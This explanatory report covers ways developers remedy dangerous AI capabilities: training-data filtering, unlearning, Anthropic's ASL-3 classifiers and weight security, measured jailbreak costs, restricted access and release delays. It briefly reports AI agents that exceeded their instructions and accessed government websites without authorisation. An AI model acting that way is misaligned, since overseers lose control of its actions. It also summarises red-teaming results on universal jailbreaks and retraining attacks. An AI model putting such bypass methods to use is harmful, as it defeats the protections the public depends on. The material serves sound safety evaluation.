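O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, drawn from either the full collection of text or a filtered version. The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 91% of documents contained at most one of these terms and passed. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and returned the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

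Because WMDP is easy to game, the team also tested the filtered models in a harder format, in which a model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance. The team then retrained them on biology papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens), and they remained substantially resistant to relearning the capability throughout. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

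One experiment shows the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it. Researchers took filtered models and models protected by representation rerouting, which they call circuit breaking, and retrained both on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered the hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models showed no more of it than before. Unrelated text can hardly teach a model about pathogens, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place, while the filtered models had none to recover.

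Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right research abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web could find such passages, though the team points out that the user could too. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text.

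This weakness can be useful in a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only for trusted users. A vetted virologist could then use the material through the same model that the public uses without it.

The retraining test was also fairly small, taking about 17 hours on two high-end processors and using roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. That would deter a casual user, but a government or a well-funded group could do far more retraining, and these results don't show how the models would hold up against it. The models were also weak. The team stopped training once the unfiltered version could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, which is only a little better than always picking the longest answer. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing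 facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Storing the knowledge where it can be cut out

Filtering depends on accurate labels, which are expensive. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A filter that flagged fewer documents would discard less of the useful science but miss more of the dangerous material. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, worry that as models become able to learn from fewer examples, even a little missed material could be enough to teach them the dangerous capability.

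Their method builds on an idea from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024). Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on text labeled dangerous, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on text labeled harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text without a clear label can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

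The method tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled dangerous text mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues first showed this by training a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish ability. A simple filter became much less effective when it missed even a little Spanish, while the new method's effect declined more slowly.

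They then trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and cut out biology. For a given level of general knowledge, the result had less biology left than a filtered model, although training needed about 6% more computing power to reach that level. The researchers also measured how much biology text it took to restore the original model's performance in the subject:

| Method | Biology text needed (tokens) |
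|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology only | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Reserved part, cut out after training | 92 million |

These results suggest a workable definition: a capability has been removed if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. No developer can promise that a skill will never return, since any model can learn biology if someone trains it on enough of it. The model with the reserved part cut out met this definition, because it needed as much text as the strictly filtered model. The RMU model needed only a seventh as much, which means that most of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove was still there.

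Of all these methods, this one comes closest to a patch. A developer that had reserved part of the model for virology could respond to an alarming report on that subject by zeroing that part the same day, and keep the full version for vetted users. But the developer would have to reserve that part before training began, and could not respond this way to a report about a subject it hadn't planned for. The evidence also comes from very small models. Less of the dangerous material leaked into the rest of the model as size grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger.

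### Copying the model without the skill

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues tried to make weak unlearning more durable through distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). They first suppressed a skill in the teacher with RMU or one of two similar methods, then trained a student from random weights to imitate the teacher. The suppressed knowledge may survive in the teacher's weights, but the student copies only the teacher's outputs, where that knowledge should no longer appear.

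The idea is attractive for remediation because it starts from the reported model and doesn't require the original training text to be perfectly labelled. It takes a lot of compute, because the student was trained for as many steps as the original model. The experiments covered languages and arithmetic, on models with up to 500 million weights. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and note that it tested only 500 steps of retraining, compared with 10,000 in their own work.

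### A new model is not a repaired one

Filtering and reserved parts both require decisions before training starts. When a tester reports a dangerous capability in a finished model, a developer that wants to use filtering has to train another model. Mozilla's patch changed some code in Firefox and reached the same users a few weeks later. Training a filtered successor is more like writing a new browser without the troublesome feature, and people keep using the old model until the successor is ready.

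Announcing a successor trained on filtered data does nothing about the reported model, so it gives no reason to end an embargo and publish the details. Those details become much less useful to an attacker once the successor has replaced the old model everywhere. A company that hosts its model can bring this about by shutting the old one down, though it would still have to guard or delete the old weights. Shutting the old model down isn't possible for a company that has published its weights. If the developer has to prepare the data, train the successor and test it again, the work is also hard to fit within the few months that CERT/CC advises as the most an embargo should last.

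Filtering the training data makes an embargo on a model easier to resolve. A developer that has held back a model because of its knowledge of pathogens can release a filtered version instead and never release the original. That would be a remedy for the public, provided the tests for the capability were good enough, but the company's staff could still use the original.

Outsiders can't yet judge how well data filtering works in the leading models. By 2025, developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

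### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Most of the encouraging results concern knowledge of biology, partly because some of that knowledge has few peaceful uses. Li and colleagues argue that a model could lose the history of bioweapons programmes without becoming much worse at general biology or at helping to develop treatments. They think unlearning may be most useful for biology and are less hopeful about hacking, where attackers and defenders mostly need the same knowledge.

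Barez and colleagues argue more generally that a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge, including harmless ones, unlike a fact, which is fairly local and which researchers can often trace to particular documents. A model that had unlearned a set of known exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts. Claude Mythos Preview is evidence for this view, because its hacking skill came from general progress in code and reasoning. Filtering out hacking tutorials would have left most of the programming text in place, and it is difficult to say which documents a stricter filter should have removed.

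In the experiment with research abstracts, filtering no longer helped once the user put the missing information in the prompt. This suggests a further problem for hacking, where much of the crucial information is in the prompt, because anyone looking for a flaw in a program will normally give the model the program. A model that reads code well may need to have memorised very little about the target, and users want models to read code well.

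Removing security knowledge could also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them, for instance in the code it writes for ordinary customers. Filtering might still help somewhat, since leaving out detailed guides to writing exploits could slow a weak model down. O'Brien and colleagues think their filtering approach would work in other fields, but they tested it only on biology, and those results are weak evidence about software flaws.

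### Evidence for the word "removed"

A developer that claims to have removed a capability should state how much retraining the model withstood, including the number of steps, the amount and kind of text, and the computing time. O'Brien and colleagues do this well. The developer should test retraining on unrelated text as well as text on the dangerous subject, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. The amount of retraining should also match what the expected attacker could do. Withstanding seventeen hours of retraining on two processors may be enough for a model meant to resist hobbyists, but it is far too little for one whose weights a foreign intelligence service might steal.

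The model should also fail when testers give it the missing information, both before and after retraining. For some subjects this requirement will be too strict, because the ability to use a supplied text is part of what makes the model useful. In those cases the developer can claim only that the model lacks certain knowledge, and should say that it can still apply that knowledge when someone provides it.

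Testers should use methods that the developer hasn't seen, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Che and colleagues' models. They should also measure the skill itself where possible. A multiple-choice test gives some indication of what a model knows about pathogens, but for hacking it would be better to count working exploits, as Carlini and colleagues did. Common tests would make claims of removal easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) brings many tampering attacks and defences into one toolkit and measures both how harmful a model becomes and how much general ability it keeps. The second measure matters because a useless model can pass any test of removal, and Tamper Attack Resistance left models nearly useless.

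No method described here has passed all of these tests. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* have the best record. They resisted relearning from 305 million tokens of biology papers but could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt. An accurate description would include both results and specify the filtered version, because O'Brien and colleagues also published the unfiltered model.

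## Blocking dangerous outputs: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

A developer that can't delete a dangerous capability can try to block the answers that would reveal it. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it had never used before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They were meant to stop people from using the model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to stop thieves from copying its weights.

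The levels come from Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023 and requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Earlier Claude models ran under ASL-2, which defended against misuse mainly by training the model to refuse. A model needs ASL-3 once it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons.

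### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had the dangerous capability these safeguards address. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and the company could no longer rule out that the model needed the stronger protections. Anthropic's policy allows it to apply a stricter standard even when it is not sure a model needs one. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

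Some of the concern came from a trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, its release document on capabilities and risks. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude averaged 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each Claude group's score by the score of the group without Claude, which gave an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

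Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8, and considered an uplift of 5 or more to create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. This was sensible because the groups were so small. Both scores had a margin of 13 points, and a control score of 22% instead of 25% would have raised the uplift to about 2.9, above the lower threshold.

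The danger may also have been smaller than the ratio suggested, because every participant made critical errors and a real attacker needs materials, practical skill and persistence as well as a written plan. Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores above 80% as evidence that a model needed ASL-3 and scores below 50% as evidence that it didn't. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic would have been concerned at 27.

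Anthropic therefore put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before it had confirmed that Opus 4 could give novices much help. This also made it hard to know when the safeguards would no longer be necessary, because Anthropic would first have had to show that the model could not give that help.

### How the blocking works

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) concentrates on attackers who need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. These attackers would need a universal jailbreak that kept the model's answers detailed and correct. The safeguards aim to make such jailbreaks hard to find and short-lived. They are not designed to stop narrower jailbreaks or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

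Real-time classifiers check both the user's request and the model's reply. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly permissible but relevant to weapons. A language model then generated example conversations in each category, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on them. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm with every token, so it can cut off a reply partway through.

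Real-time classifiers have to be fast and cheap to run. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers after the conversation. These can't block an answer the user has already received, but they can alert Anthropic to a jailbreak and show how often the real-time classifiers fail.

Anthropic exempts some customers from the blocking because their work, such as developing vaccines, may need answers that the classifiers would block. It manually checks that these organisations are legitimate, have followed its rules and have adequate security. It continues to monitor them and can turn the blocking back on.

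Anthropic designed the remaining measures on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the safeguards. It pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and breadth. If a skilled tester needed about 50 hours to find a good one, the top reward would come to $520 an hour. Anthropic also hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys, especially keys belonging to exempt customers.

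Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. A more fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to address. For the quicker fix, a language model writes many variations on the reported attack, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half, where the share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although evaluation and deployment could add days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, with false alarms on one set of biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

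Anthropic's approach comes fairly close to Project Zero's idea of a comprehensive patch, because it tries to block related attacks as well as the reported one. Still, Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available about one day in every five to ten, or less often. An attacker working for three months could therefore have nine to eighteen days of access. Anthropic expected the jailbreaks to make the answers worse, and interruptions would slow someone who needed constant advice. But a patient attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak worked.

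### Protecting the weights

Someone who stole the weights could run the model without these classifiers, so ASL-3 also includes security measures. Anthropic introduced more than 100 controls, most of them standard practice at security-conscious companies. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Company computers block software that Anthropic hasn't approved, and some changes to sensitive code require extra review.

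One less common measure limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, copying them under such a limit is slow. At one megabyte per second, one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy, giving security staff time to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that even an intruder deep in its systems would struggle to remove the weights undetected.

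The security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees, among others. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated" insiders, whom the policy defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic says it excludes the state programmes and non-state groups because further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous.

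This reasoning is more convincing for a state that keeps the stolen model to itself than for one that passes it on. Anthropic thought a thief was unlikely to make an unsafeguarded copy widely available, partly because it expected to find out and have the copy shut down. A shutdown might work against a website offering the model, but not against copies that people had already downloaded.

### What Anthropic had promised

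Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, describes the release of Opus 4 as the first real test of Anthropic's 2023 pledge not to release certain models until it had developed suitable safeguards. Anthropic kept the central part of that pledge, since it applied ASL-3 without being certain that Opus 4 needed it. Critics objected that it had changed other parts.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made this argument on the day of the release in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). The 2023 policy had committed Anthropic to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the company would know what came next before it released a model at the third level. The policy in force in May 2025 didn't publicly define ASL-4 in the way that commitment had required.

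An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. A revision in October 2024 had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and no longer required the company to define future levels in advance. Anthropic later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations" (tests that would show a model approaching the next level), which were missing. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, because it had never determined that Opus 4 reached ASL-3.

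Lovely was right that the commitment had changed. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website but hadn't explicitly flagged it in the main version history. The company also pointed out that it couldn't rewrite the policy at will. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This is a real procedure, but Anthropic designed it and judges its own compliance with the policy.

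Another reader pointed to a second change, made about a week before the release, that weakened the security requirements. Lovely considered it the more significant retreat. If a developer can revise the standard for its own remedy, meeting that standard is weaker evidence of safety than passing a test set by someone else.

### How hard the classifiers are to beat

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two versions of the technology behind the ASL-3 classifiers. For the first, 405 invited testers tried to get answers to ten dangerous questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did.

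The second version was more practical. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, so they are weak evidence of how well this version would withstand determined attackers.

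A later public challenge, which used classifiers for chemical weapons, was less reassuring. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them did so on all eight. The fastest took an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

The answers they obtained were usually less detailed than an unguarded model's, but Anthropic acknowledged that people had probably stopped improving each answer once it passed. On one of the eight questions, the average passing answer scored 4.8 points, slightly above the unguarded model's 4.4.

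Anthropic also ran a small trial to see whether a jailbreak would help novices. It split 24 people without biology experience into three groups. One had only the internet, one had an unguarded model, and one had a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. People with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans for acquiring a virus than the other two groups. Those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, even though technical problems had given them an extra day. This is encouraging, but with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

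Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested the classifiers it planned to use. It applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting attempts. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, up from 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood the 3,000 hours of attacks. New methods are a harder test, because a classifier that blocks known attacks can still miss new ones.

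*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes classifiers that need much less compute. The previous output classifier read only the reply, whereas the new "exchange classifier" reads it together with the request. This improved detection but increased the safeguards' compute use by half. In the final system, a probe first checks the activations that the model already produces while writing its reply, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate language model, which examines them more closely.

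The table compares four versions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
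| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost makes it much easier for a company to keep the safeguards switched on. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because it depends on very few successful attacks. If testers had found one more high-risk vulnerability in the final system, its rate would have been the second worst in the table. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model.

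The bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools. A lack of reports from bounty hunters is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

Some bypasses make the model less useful. Two of them cut Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the two worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

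### How long an expert needs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025 it reported finding one in every system it had tested, but for biological misuse the time required had increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (a group that simulates attacks), described a similar increase in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

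The extra protection covers a narrow range of subjects. Davies said one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributed the improvement to effort and investment, and found that more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. A developer can therefore strengthen its safeguards without waiting for a more capable model, but it may have to repeat the work for each dangerous subject.

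In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret, because an expert who spends weeks building a tool that finds jailbreaks unaided may need little time for each one after the first. The latest published time is from May 2026, when Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This is close to the earlier figure of seven hours, but the two measurements concern different subjects, so they don't show a trend.

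FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, instead measured the cost of finding attacks in dollars. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it reported trying 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques on each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those two above $14,200.

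FAR.AI described its test, which used only basic attacks, as a minimum standard. The results show that well-defended models can resist methods that break others, but not how those models would fare against a team with new methods and plenty of time. The results also show a limit to what a single company can do, because an attacker blocked by Claude can turn to Grok.

Researchers at Cisco got through more quickly, bypassing the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtaining potentially dangerous answers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Their result is largely compatible with the earlier ones, because getting some dangerous answers is easier than finding a method that works across a whole subject, which ASL-3 was mainly designed to prevent. The Cisco result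 is more relevant to attackers who need only a little help. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection against such attackers was weaker, although it considered these threats less likely.

### A safeguard that Anthropic later loosened

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it developed a more precise classifier. Anthropic had stronger grounds for concern than it had with Opus 4, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor.

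Blocked questions went to a less capable model. This protected the public from some misuse but also kept patients, students and doctors from getting Fable 5's help. Strict safeguards can cause serious problems in an emergency. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, while they worked on a hantavirus outbreak.

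On 7 August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology questions diverted to another model fell by about 85%. Users could get more help with topics such as symptoms, lab results and clinical work. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are useful for both medicine and weapons, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

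The revised classifier let users access more of the model's capability without changing what the model could do. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for how often it missed such requests. Users would have noticed the additional answers immediately, but any loss of protection would be much harder to see from outside.

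A claim that a safeguard has fixed a problem should therefore include the version and the date. FAR.AI published its results for Fable 5 on 29 July, nine days before the change, so they are evidence about the broad classifier. The narrower one might do just as well, but someone would have to test it. A later software update can also reintroduce an old flaw, but by accident, since Mozilla has no reason to put a memory error back into Firefox. Anthropic has good reasons to loosen a classifier that blocks doctors, and will probably do so again.

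### Whether blocking counts as a remedy

The ASL-3 safeguards fail the removal test because they left Opus 4's underlying capability unchanged. Exempt customers could use that capability without the real-time classifiers, and anyone who stole the weights could use it without any of the external safeguards. An undiscovered jailbreak could also give ordinary users some access to it.

Anthropic argues that the risk is acceptable, which is closer to the FDA's approach to medical devices. Anthropic says it can't reliably quantify the risk of a CBRN attack, and it interprets its policy as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. It doesn't promise to close every path. It judges additional harm against the tools attackers had in 2023, so a competitor's later release doesn't make Anthropic's model look safer.

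The measurements of expert time, like exploitability scores for medical devices, show how hard an attack is but not how likely it is. Dozens of hours of skilled work is a serious obstacle for an amateur, and the evidence that ASL-3 reduces the risk from amateurs is fairly good. The evidence is much weaker for a well-funded group that can hire experts, automate the search and keep a successful jailbreak secret. Anthropic thinks bounty hunters or other testers would probably find the same jailbreak first, but the experts succeeded where its bounty programme had failed, which is a reason to doubt this.

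ASL-3 does better on availability, since Anthropic can update the classifiers on its own servers. The people at risk depend on Anthropic's reports and on outside testers such as AISI to learn whether the classifiers work. AISI found gaps in every leading model it examined. ASL-3 also doesn't qualify for the VEX label "not affected" as long as people keep finding universal jailbreaks.

Calling an individual jailbreak remediated is easier to justify than calling the underlying capability remediated. Anthropic's policy uses the word this way when it requires the company to quickly identify and remediate "compromises of the deployed system." If a retrained classifier blocks a reported jailbreak and close variations of it, and testers confirm this on the version in use, the developer can reasonably say it has fixed that jailbreak. The fix may justify ending an embargo on the jailbreak's details,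 provided they wouldn't help someone attack another company's model or find the next jailbreak. It doesn't show that the underlying capability has become safe to describe in full.

ASL-3 can also justify ending an embargo on a model, but only for access through the developer's own systems. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public on this basis while keeping the weights private. The policy warns that the required red-teaming tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if a developer publishes the weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access, because people could then easily bypass or remove the safeguards.

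## Restricting access and delaying release

A developer that has neither removed a capability nor found a reliable way to block it can still decide who gets the model and when. These decisions don't change the model's weights. Restricting access gives some people more of the model's capability than others, and delaying release keeps all of it from the public for a while.

### Who gets the full version of GPT-6 Astra

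OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with different limits for different users, mainly because it was worried about hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version sold to ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests, according to the company's launch announcement.

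OpenAI had already restricted an earlier model, GPT-5.6, which it first gave only to vetted partners because the US government had asked it to.

Vetting means checking who an applicant is, what they want the model for, and whether they can keep their access secure. Anthropic does this by hand for the customers it exempts from its weapons classifiers. The developer then assigns each approved user to a tier that determines which safeguards are switched off. For example, a hospital checking its own network might need help finding flaws but not writing exploits, so it could go in a lower tier than a security firm.

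Monitoring trusted users after approval is harder than monitoring the public. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weak points, sends a model much the same requests as a criminal would. A classifier that processes only the conversation can't detect whether the target's owner gave permission, so the developer has to look for other signs, such as a sudden large increase in an account's activity or new work on targets that don't belong to the customer.

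Restricted access is useful because it lets defenders use a capability before most attackers can, which was the idea behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But it protects the public only as well as the safeguards on the lower access tiers work. If ordinary customers use the same weights behind a classifier, a jailbreak could give them some of the capability that the developer meant to reserve for vetted users.

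### When an approved user is compromised

Someone who steals an approved user's password or access key gets whatever access that user's tier allows. This is less serious than stealing the weights, because the developer can close the account. But the developer can't take back an exploit the thief has already obtained, so the harm depends heavily on how quickly somebody notices the theft.

The chance of such a theft rises with the number of approved users. If each of n organisations independently has a probability p of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The values of p below are invented for illustration.

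| Approved organisations | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% |

In practice the risks are not independent, because many companies share suppliers and one break-in can expose several of them. The table also assumes that all organisations are equally secure. A developer usually approves the best-defended applicants first, so later ones are likely to be riskier. These later applicants may include the organisations that most need help. A US executive order of June 2026 is meant to get advanced models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which can afford a large security team.

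OpenAI plans to widen access to Astra and loosen its cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. It has good reason to do this, because a tool that only a few testers can use won't protect many networks. But evidence that a capability was safe with ten organisations is only weak evidence that it will be safe with a thousand. A developer should treat a large expansion much like a new release, and check again how quickly it can detect a stolen account.

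Restricting access justifies lifting the embargo on the model only for approved users. It is a poor reason to publish a jailbreak, because people outside that group could try the jailbreak on the public version. When a developer says that a capability is "limited to trusted users", it should also say roughly how many trusted users there are and which safeguards it has switched off for them.

### Thirty days for the US government

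The executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June also invites developers to delay releasing their models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Federal agencies develop a set of classified tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

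The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes this as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. The government can't veto a release, because the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer could let officials test a model for 30 days and then release it even if they found it alarming, or it could decline to take part. Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalties for declining, but they think companies that do so may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts.

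The 30-day period meets CERT/CC's requirement that an embargo have a clear end. It is weaker as a remedy because it can end before anyone has fixed anything. Thirty days is also short for repairs. Trail of Bits gives a software vendor 90 days to patch a flaw, and a capable model may find thousands. Officials could usefully spend the time identifying the most exposed government systems and starting work on them, but most of the repairs would have to come later.

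### GPT-6.1 Astra and "the bar"

Developers also delay models on their own initiative. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes to worries among the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

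Delay is more promising for this problem than for a dangerous skill, because further training might stop the model from overstepping its instructions without making it worse at programming. OpenAI could then release a corrected version, although testers would have to check that it stayed within its instructions on tasks it hadn't seen before.

Outsiders would still find it hard to judge the result, because they can't tell from "the bar" which test the model failed or by how much. If OpenAI announced that a later version met the bar, they would have to trust that OpenAI had changed the model rather than the bar.

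### What Anthropic postponed

Dario Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic on 30 November 2026, including one to pretraining, the initial stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he writes that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Some press accounts confused the delays. CyberScoop, for example, tied the six weeks to the release of the company's latest model. Scripps News correctly separates the pretraining delay from the pause in releases.

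Amodei gave a different reason for the pause in releases. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", so it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers. He also mentioned a delay inside the company.

| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | What it wanted to do first |
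|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Improve the misuse classifiers |
| Full use of one frontier model by staff | No date given | Continue testing, strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | January 2027 at the earliest | Protect the weights better, improve alignment |

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay and that the company would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

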